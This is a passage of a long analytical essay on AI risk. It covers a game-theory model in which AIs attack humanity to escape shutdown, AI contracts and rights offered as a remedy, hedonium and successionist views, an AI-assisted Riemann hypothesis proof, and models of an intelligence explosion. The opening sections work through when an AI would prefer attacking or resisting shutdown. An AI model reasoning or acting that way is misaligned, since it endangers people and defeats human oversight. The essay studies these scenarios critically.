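Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ even partly from the owner's, the owner does best to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between AIs and humanity. In the game, "attack" means any action that would permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first.

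| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans, who face the same choice. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs ranked in the same order would lead to the same result. That order rests on the assumptions that the winner takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of it, and that it is better to attack than to be caught defending.

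Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, since they already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also consider a law that bans deleting AIs but still lets owners make them work. In their example, an obedient AI then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500, which is enough to keep the peace. But a small change in the payoffs can make this arrangement fail. Humans must give up more than 1,000 of what they would have gained by attacking to keep the AIs obedient, and must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. They can't do both if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would go on honouring a right that requires them to give up so much.

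Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goal. A contract not to exterminate each other would be unenforceable because no court would survive a breach, but courts can enforce small bargains. Salib and Goldstein give each side 3 points per bargain and an attacker 5,000 points for a successful attack. An attack ends all trade, but bargains can go on indefinitely, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned more than 5,000 points.

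This calculation treats a bargain far in the future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this would generally just mean that more bargains were needed, but that isn't always so. Suppose that after each bargain there is a chance $q$ that another will follow. The expected total is then

$$3+3q+3q^2+\dots=\frac{3}{1-q},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if $q$ is above 99.94%. An AI that saw more than a 0.06% chance of trade ending after each bargain would do better to attack a peaceful humanity, however long it was prepared to wait. The threshold depends on the made-up payoffs, but peace in this model clearly needs both sides to be very confident that trade will last. Even then, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack should attack too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and see the law partly as a way for each side to signal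 that it means to cooperate.

Evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade encourages peace. Religious violence is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involves a party that can copy itself or grow much stronger within months.

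The proposal is mainly for AIs of roughly human ability. Salib and Goldstein write that if an AI could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, granting it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." The proposal also depends on people still having something that AIs want to buy. And an AI might use its earnings to become too strong to need peace, so Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely.

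They do think that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it had nothing to lose from a war. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each more than that. If the AI is certain to win, it can expect 80% from fighting, and a settlement might leave humanity with anything from almost nothing to 20%. If its victory would also destroy nothing, no settlement could give it more than fighting would. The argument therefore offers people least protection against the kind of machine in the popular claim.

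### When the moral truth is bad news

Moral convergence could also lead a machine to get rid of people. Häggström recalls that Bostrom supposes the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that discovered this and acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that efficient, so the machine would convert them too. Bostrom suggested that anyone able to choose the machine's values could compromise by keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals and letting the machine have the other hundred billion galaxies.

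Müller and Cannon accept that ethics might favour human extinction, but doubt that we should then call extinction a risk. Dung thinks we probably ought not to resist in that case. Both responses assume that the machine is right about ethics, which people would have no obvious way to check.

This is about as close as the serious literature comes to describing a machine that judges humanity and decides against it. Such a machine needs the same moral insight and motivation that optimists hope would protect us, whereas a paperclip machine kills people without judging them.

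Some people have concluded that machines should succeed us. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described future robots as humanity's offspring and was content for them to surpass us. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI and welcome it instead of resisting. But parents usually hope to live alongside their grown children. Nobody knows whether these successors would have any experiences, and if they had none, even a galaxy full of them might include no one who benefited.

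On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further function. Torres, a fierce critic of such ideas, collected reactions to the post. Gary Marcus took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI said Musk had claimed we are building a successor species.

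Musk had already used the metaphor in April 2025, in a post reproduced by the Bulgarian newspaper Trud. He wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader for digital superintelligence, and that he had said so years before. That post could be read as a gloomy forecast, but the word "success" makes the later one an endorsement, though it still doesn't say that people should die out. Later that month, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that he couldn't imagine humans staying in control of vastly greater digital intelligence and hoped it would be nice to us, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*. In February, Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk didn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, provided the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz also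 considers Musk an unreliable narrator.

Someone can want machines to take charge without wanting them to replace people. Torres describes a plan, which Alexander helped set out, for humanity to willingly hand power to trustworthy AIs that would then look after it. Torres suspects Alexander of wanting humans to disappear, but the passage Torres quotes says only that banning smarter-than-human AI for ever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

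Musk's and Sutton's views on humanity's prospects matter because people decide what to build and how carefully, though those views are no evidence of what a superintelligence would conclude. Someone who would count AI taking over from humanity as a success has less reason to fund safeguards against it, and Musk controls an AI company, xAI. Mowshowitz reports that xAI's former safety team has left and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there.

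## Has a machine done anything beyond human understanding?

The popular claim describes a machine with no counterpart in human or computer experience. Machines can surpass people in three ways, and only one would fully justify that description.

A machine can be better than anyone at something people also do, as pocket calculators have been at arithmetic for half a century. It can also produce something correct that nobody yet understands, or something people could never understand, however much time and teaching they had.

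It is hard to show that something is beyond human understanding, because people who have failed to understand it for ten years may succeed in the eleventh. If David Deutsch is right that people can learn any explanation a machine could find, nothing a machine finds is beyond human understanding in principle. But some truths are certainly out of reach in practice. Suppose a formula could give, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then settle whether a statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle this for every statement. So no such formula exists, and some statements have only proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. To show that a machine had proved one of these statements, someone would have to show that it has no proof short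 enough to read.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=\frac{1}{1^s}+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. He guessed that every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even integers. The zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers fall along the number line. If Riemann was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below $x$ is never off by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. Below $10^{24}$ there are about $1.8\times10^{22}$ primes, and the error would be on the order of a trillion.

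In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

OpenAI followed on 6 October, publishing the 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results in the release, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706. OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some of the papers, according to Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. The most important result was the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", the statement that no zero has a real part above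 some fixed number smaller than 1. One of OpenAI's preprints sets that number at 7/8. When counting the primes below $10^{24}$, this allows an error of around $10^{21}$, which is far larger than the trillion allowed by the Riemann hypothesis but much smaller than anyone had proved before.

Number theorists could follow the argument within weeks. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques it used, told Quanta Magazine that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". By November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) had given another proof, although this one excludes zeros only beyond 599/600. OpenAI's model therefore did better than people at something people do, but experts could still understand how.

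### Alpöge and Claude

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, says his own project with an internal version of Claude ran from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November. On 20 November he posted a four-page note claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet $L$-functions. He released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument.

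Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) traces the argument back to Stepanov's method, which proved an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method builds a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point of the curve. The polynomial's degree limits how many such zeros it can have, and therefore how many points the curve can have. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to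 Claude, was to imitate one with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another.

High divisibility seems to serve the same purpose as repeated zeros did for Stepanov. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, if $2^{20}$ divides a whole number, the number is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size. Proving that it is smaller than a million therefore proves that it is zero.

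Nobody can check which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut. He says the cynical reading of that timing is false. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* cites a *Washington Post* quote from the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who described the partnership as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". This is probably the fairest description available, since neither Alpöge nor Claude is known to have been able to produce the proof alone.

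### What the proof checkers established

At the core of Lean is a small program, the kernel, that goes through a proof one step at a time and rejects any step its built-in logic doesn't allow. A theorem that passes does follow from the axioms, whether a person or a machine came up with the argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this "hyper-literal" software with statistical software such as Claude.

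That leaves two possible errors. The kernel might have a bug, or the theorem at the end of the code might not be the Riemann hypothesis. Programmers guard against bugs by writing several kernels independently, in different languages, so that they are unlikely to share a mistake. Alpöge used the existing definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library, and people read that definition to confirm that it matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

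The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof on 21 November, a day after its release. Mint (2026) quotes their statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Two of the checkers they used, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compile and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. The proof's five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that those theorems depend on and found no errors. After these checks, a mistake in the proof is about as unlikely as a mistake in any mathematical proof can be.

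Alpöge and Claude's proof held although nobody could read it, but a rival proof that mathematicians could read failed, which shows how much checking matters. Alessandro Masullo had written the rival proof, a 940-page argument for the hypothesis, without AI, and a colleague announced it within hours of Alpöge's note. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and one step that amounted to assuming the hypothesis itself.

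### How much of it people can explain

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge's note said that a version in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said that this had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Many newspapers had repeated the figure, which made understanding the proof look hopeless.

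The code was long partly because it was wasteful. Volunteers who tried to trim it automatically could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. But on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two complete rewrites, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Jay (2026) writes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine. Rubinstein found that the short version proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it.

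A person who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read the original proof and less than a month to read the short version. Ten seconds is optimistic for a line of Lean, and a reader could follow every line without seeing why the argument works. Still, five days of rewriting turned a proof that no one could read in full into one that a determined specialist could.

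Explanations in ordinary mathematical language came almost as fast:

| Account | Length | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide (22 November) | 265 pages | Rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove |
| Jimmie Adriazola's reconstruction | 73 pages | Lists the steps it takes on trust |
| Two expositions linked to the Lean code | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | Largely the work of AI, with no full human review |
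| Olga Holtz's note (2 December) | 6 pages | Doesn't prove the key inequality |

A team in Zagreb also says it used its own AI platform to publish the first readable article on the whole proof, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*.

Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, explains why the Riemann hypothesis follows from a single inequality. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes how she takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers $j^4$. She multiplies each sample by $4j^3$, roughly the gap to the next fourth power, so that the samples approximate a continuous average. If even one zero lay off Riemann's line, the sum would rise above a certain bound, so the hypothesis is true if the sum always stays below it. Holtz relies on the Lean code for the hard part, which is showing that the sum does stay below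 the bound.

People can therefore explain how the last part of the argument works, and they have AI-written explanations of the rest. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still reported that James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, thought no human fully understood the proof. It is correct but not yet understood. It has been shortened quickly, which suggests that people can understand it, and nothing suggests otherwise. But AI did much of the shortening and explaining, so mathematicians already rely on AI to make an AI's work readable.

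Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that the Riemann argument is a proof, because they think a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. Many mathematicians share their disappointment. But on this definition, the same argument would become a proof once somebody explained it well, with no change to its logic. Whether or not it counts as a proof, a machine helped to establish a truth that people had sought for 167 years, using reasoning they couldn't follow at the time.

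Computers have contributed to famous proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, and used a computer to work through its many cases. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude supplied the key idea in the Riemann proof. There is no record of an earlier computer making a comparable contribution.

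### Move 37 and the grandmasters

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The term comes from a Go match in March 2016 between Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than convention allowed at that stage, and commentators wondered if it was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing itself, and it estimated the chance that a person would choose the move at about one in ten thousand. Its search favoured the move anyway, and AlphaGo won the game.

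Experts came to see the point of move 37 during the game and the analysis that followed, and professionals have since borrowed many of AlphaGo's ideas. The move was correct but not understood for a short time, and it is now an example of a machine playing a human game better than humans do. It also shows that a system trained on human examples can depart from human habits when it has a clear score to aim for.

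In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can deliberately learn such ideas from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess without any human games. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to strategic concepts, then discarded concepts that already appeared in human play or that another network couldn't learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new positions.

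The experiment tested only four players. It had no comparison group, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that were hardest to teach, which made success more likely. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman machine's concepts, but it doesn't show how many of the rest they could learn. The discarded concepts are the best place to look for ideas that people can't understand.

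### How far machines have come

The best score on Chollet's ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games, rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months. GPT-6 Astra achieved that score, and it scored 99.9% when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. People can solve every game, so a perfect score would only mean that a machine had matched them.

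The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the group Epoch AI, is closer to the edge of human ability. The best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected many of the problems between those dates, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Few if any mathematicians could do so well across all the fields the problems cover. But the people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so Astra's score belongs in the same class as superhuman chess.

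The speed surprised good forecasters too. In September, OpenAI had already claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

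### The space of possible minds

In theory, machine minds could be very different from ours if human minds fill only a small part of the space of possible minds. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, argued that no single line divides things with minds from things without, and wanted researchers to map the many ways in which behaving systems can vary. Shanahan (2016), in *Conscious Exotica*, charted animals and imagined machines by how humanlike they are and how capable of consciousness, and asked what might lie in the regions far from us.

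Like the orthogonality thesis, though, this concerns what is possible. Companies train models on human writing, which makes them more like human minds than a random pick from all possible minds would be.

The models also seem to become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models given photographs with language models given the captions of those photographs. A model turns each item into a long list of numbers, and items with similar lists are neighbours. The paper measured how closely the neighbours in one model matched those in another. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, even though they were trained only on text. The paper suggests that all such systems are converging on one statistical picture of reality. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper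 leaves open whether that is a lot.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) translated the internal codes of one text model into those of another without any matching examples, which would be very hard if the two had little structure in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some standard measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. After a correction for this, most of the large-scale agreement disappeared, although models still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours.

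If convergence is real, it makes machines beyond human understanding less likely, whether it comes from shared human data or from the structure of the world, because people have access to both. But agreement about captioned photographs is weak evidence about ideas at the frontier of mathematics.

The Riemann proof is better evidence, and so far it looks fairly human. According to Jay, only 6.6% of the original code is the final argument, and the rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Tao had said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and the chain of theta lifts may be such a connection. Jonathan Keating of Oxford saw "completely different ingredients" from those in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’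 greatest challenge*. Maynard told the same outlet that it was too early to say how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Nobody has yet identified a part of the proof that doesn't derive from human mathematics.

### Brilliant in places

After the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had used it in an example where an AI asked to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to help with the task. Claude and Alpöge solved the problem in about six weeks with much less hardware than the example supposed, though this is little evidence of what an AI with unlimited ambitions would do.

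Doing something beyond human understanding may also take much less than general superintelligence. *Understanding AI* suggests that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a program like Lean can reject every invalid proof, and a model can try again as many times as needed. Medicine and materials science have no comparable check, so an unexplained answer there could easily be wrong.

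Outsiders can't test the most capable systems because the companies haven't released them. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees there thought the unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Even so, Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that these models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, a standard very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

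## Can machine intelligence improve itself past all comparison?

The fastest route from such models to a superintelligence would be an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) turned Good's few lines about such an explosion into an argument whose premises people can examine one at a time.

### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

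1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a ban, stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

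He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce intelligence faster. The second depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods, such as copying a brain, don't lead any further, because a more exact copy isn't cleverer. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer, and today's models come from learning algorithms.

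The third premise is Good's. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. This works only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

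If the thesis fails, each machine can design a better one forever without any of them becoming a superintelligence. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains total only about 21%.

Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that small differences in design ability among humans have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. This example is weak support because Turing built on other people's mathematics and it took many engineers to build working computers, so we can't tell from it how much one person's extra ability contributed.

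Chalmers has a better answer to people who, like Kelly, deny that there is a single scale of intelligence. The argument needs only some ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system make systems with more of the same ability. If that ability grows rapidly, any ability correlated with it will grow too. But a machine that became extremely good at programming might not become much better at biology or at winning a war, and Chalmers admits that nobody knows how closely such abilities are correlated.

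### A model of the feedback

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) replace the proportionality thesis with a number that can in principle be measured. They suppose that AI does all AI research and the amount of hardware stays fixed, so only software improves. Let $r$ be the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

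Doubling the software's capability doubles the amount of research the AIs can do, for example because twice as many copies now fit on the same chips. But the easiest ideas have gone. By the definition of $r$, the total effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$ for each doubling, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. A workforce twice as large does that work in

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

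times as long as the last doubling took.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If $r=2$, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6 months. The times shrink so quickly that the whole endless series has a finite sum,

$$\frac{12}{1-2^{-1/2}}\approx 41\text{ months}.$$

If $r=1$, every doubling takes 12 months and progress is exponential. If $r=0.7$, the second doubling takes about 16 months and the third about 22, so progress slows.

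Software can't double in efficiency infinitely many times in 41 months. At $r=2$, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours, which is less time than many single AI experiments need. By then the software would be doing about a million times as much with the same chips. Any task takes some minimum amount of computing, so the savings eventually run out and $r$ falls to zero. The model therefore stops applying before the doublings become infinite, and the 41-month figure doesn't predict when a singularity would happen. But software could still become superintelligent if it doubled enough times before $r$ dropped below 1.

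Progress could also be fast for a while without exploding. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes one month and $r$ is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

The model measures the total amount of thinking the AIs do, and counts a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of the old ones. A millionfold gain might therefore amount to a million times as many competent researchers, which Bostrom would call a collective superintelligence. We can't tell from the model whether enough of these doublings would also produce a mind different in kind.

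### What value $r$ has had

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people improving it has grown. Eth and Davidson collect such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of $r$ | Second doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 14.3 months |
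| Linear programming | 1.1 | 11.3 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 9.8 months |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 9.3 months |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 7.3 months |

Most of these estimates of $r$ are slightly above 1, but they are very uncertain. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. They raise this estimate because the data leave out improvements made after a model's main training and count only savings in computing, not new abilities. Correcting each omission might double $r$, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and the AIs in their scenario would not.

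The final range has 1 somewhere in the middle, and the adjustments that produced it rest largely on judgement. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" and that nobody can be confident either way.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens once AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They expect a significant further acceleration just as AI overtakes top scientists, but admit that their results depend strongly on guesswork and subjective judgement. The paper also relies heavily on the same estimates as Eth and Davidson, so the two papers are not independent evidence. A commenter on the 2025 paper complained that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five laboratory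 employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) blame flawed data and models for the wide disagreement among experts. In one possible experiment, a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and measure how much progress each makes. That would be expensive, and no company is known to have done it.

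### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that supporters of the hypothesis have given far too little evidence that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives several reasons to expect less growth than that.

One reason self-improvement might slow down is that good ideas become harder to find. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going in the 2010s took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

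But in the growth model, this example supports the other side. Eighteen times as many researchers is just over four doublings of effort. Over the same four decades, transistor numbers doubled about twenty times, which makes $r$ roughly 5. Eth and Davidson quote similar figures for computer hardware. Falling returns prevent an explosion only if they fall faster than the workforce grows. Chip-making relied on human researchers, whose numbers grew slowly, whereas copies of an AI researcher could multiply as fast as the software improved.

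Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, and experiments are the obvious candidate in AI research, just as Kelly raised the problem of slow experiments in biology and physics. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so AIs could run more of them on the same chips. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and infer the behaviour of large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

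Small experiments might also be a poor guide because some improvements help only in very large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that much past progress has been of this kind. If this pattern is inherent to the technology, AI would level off on fixed hardware, however good its algorithms became. But researchers may have found improvements for large models because they had ever more computing power and looked for ways to use it. Nobody knows which explanation is right, and the answer affects whether AI could keep improving itself without more hardware.

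The months it takes to train a large model are another bottleneck. Eth and Davidson argue that this would delay an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent it. For example, if algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten training from two months to about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to make a more powerful model.

Thorstad's third objection is that there are physical limits. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and computers need energy and money. Like Kelly's proposed limit, these rule out an explosion only if they lie close to human ability. Chalmers would find that surprising, because it would mean that evolution had reached the ceiling only recently. Eth and Davidson add that the first AI able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which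 suggests there will be plenty of room for improvement. Neither argument shows how far above us the ceiling is.

Thorstad's most interesting objection is that in chess, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady, linear gains in performance. AI as a whole shows a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in computing power for training adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is roughly the gap between the Claude models of February 2025 and mid-2026. A thousandfold improvement in software would then add about 45 points, so on this index an explosion in software would look like fast but otherwise ordinary progress.

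Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. So it may be pointless to argue about whether intelligence itself would explode. It is more useful to ask what an AI 45 points above today's could do, which the index doesn't measure.

### How much AI research AI already does

All of this concerns a future in which AI does all AI research and development. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work.

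A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is remarkable if the measure is sound, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and nobody outside the company has reproduced them. The figure also describes a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the old workload instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. So the 26% is compatible with Anthropic's other finding, that its progress has not shown a sustained twofold acceleration.

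OpenAI reported in the same month that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), humans still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Cunningham and colleagues gather several other measurements:

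| Measurement | Who made it | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from using AI | Anthropic, by surveying its staff | About 4 times | People judged their own productivity |
| Gain from using AI | METR, by surveying technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | The same |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times the 2024 level | More code isn't the same as more progress |
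| Choosing what to do next in research | Anthropic, comparing Claude with its researchers | Claude's choice was better 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic tested its own model |

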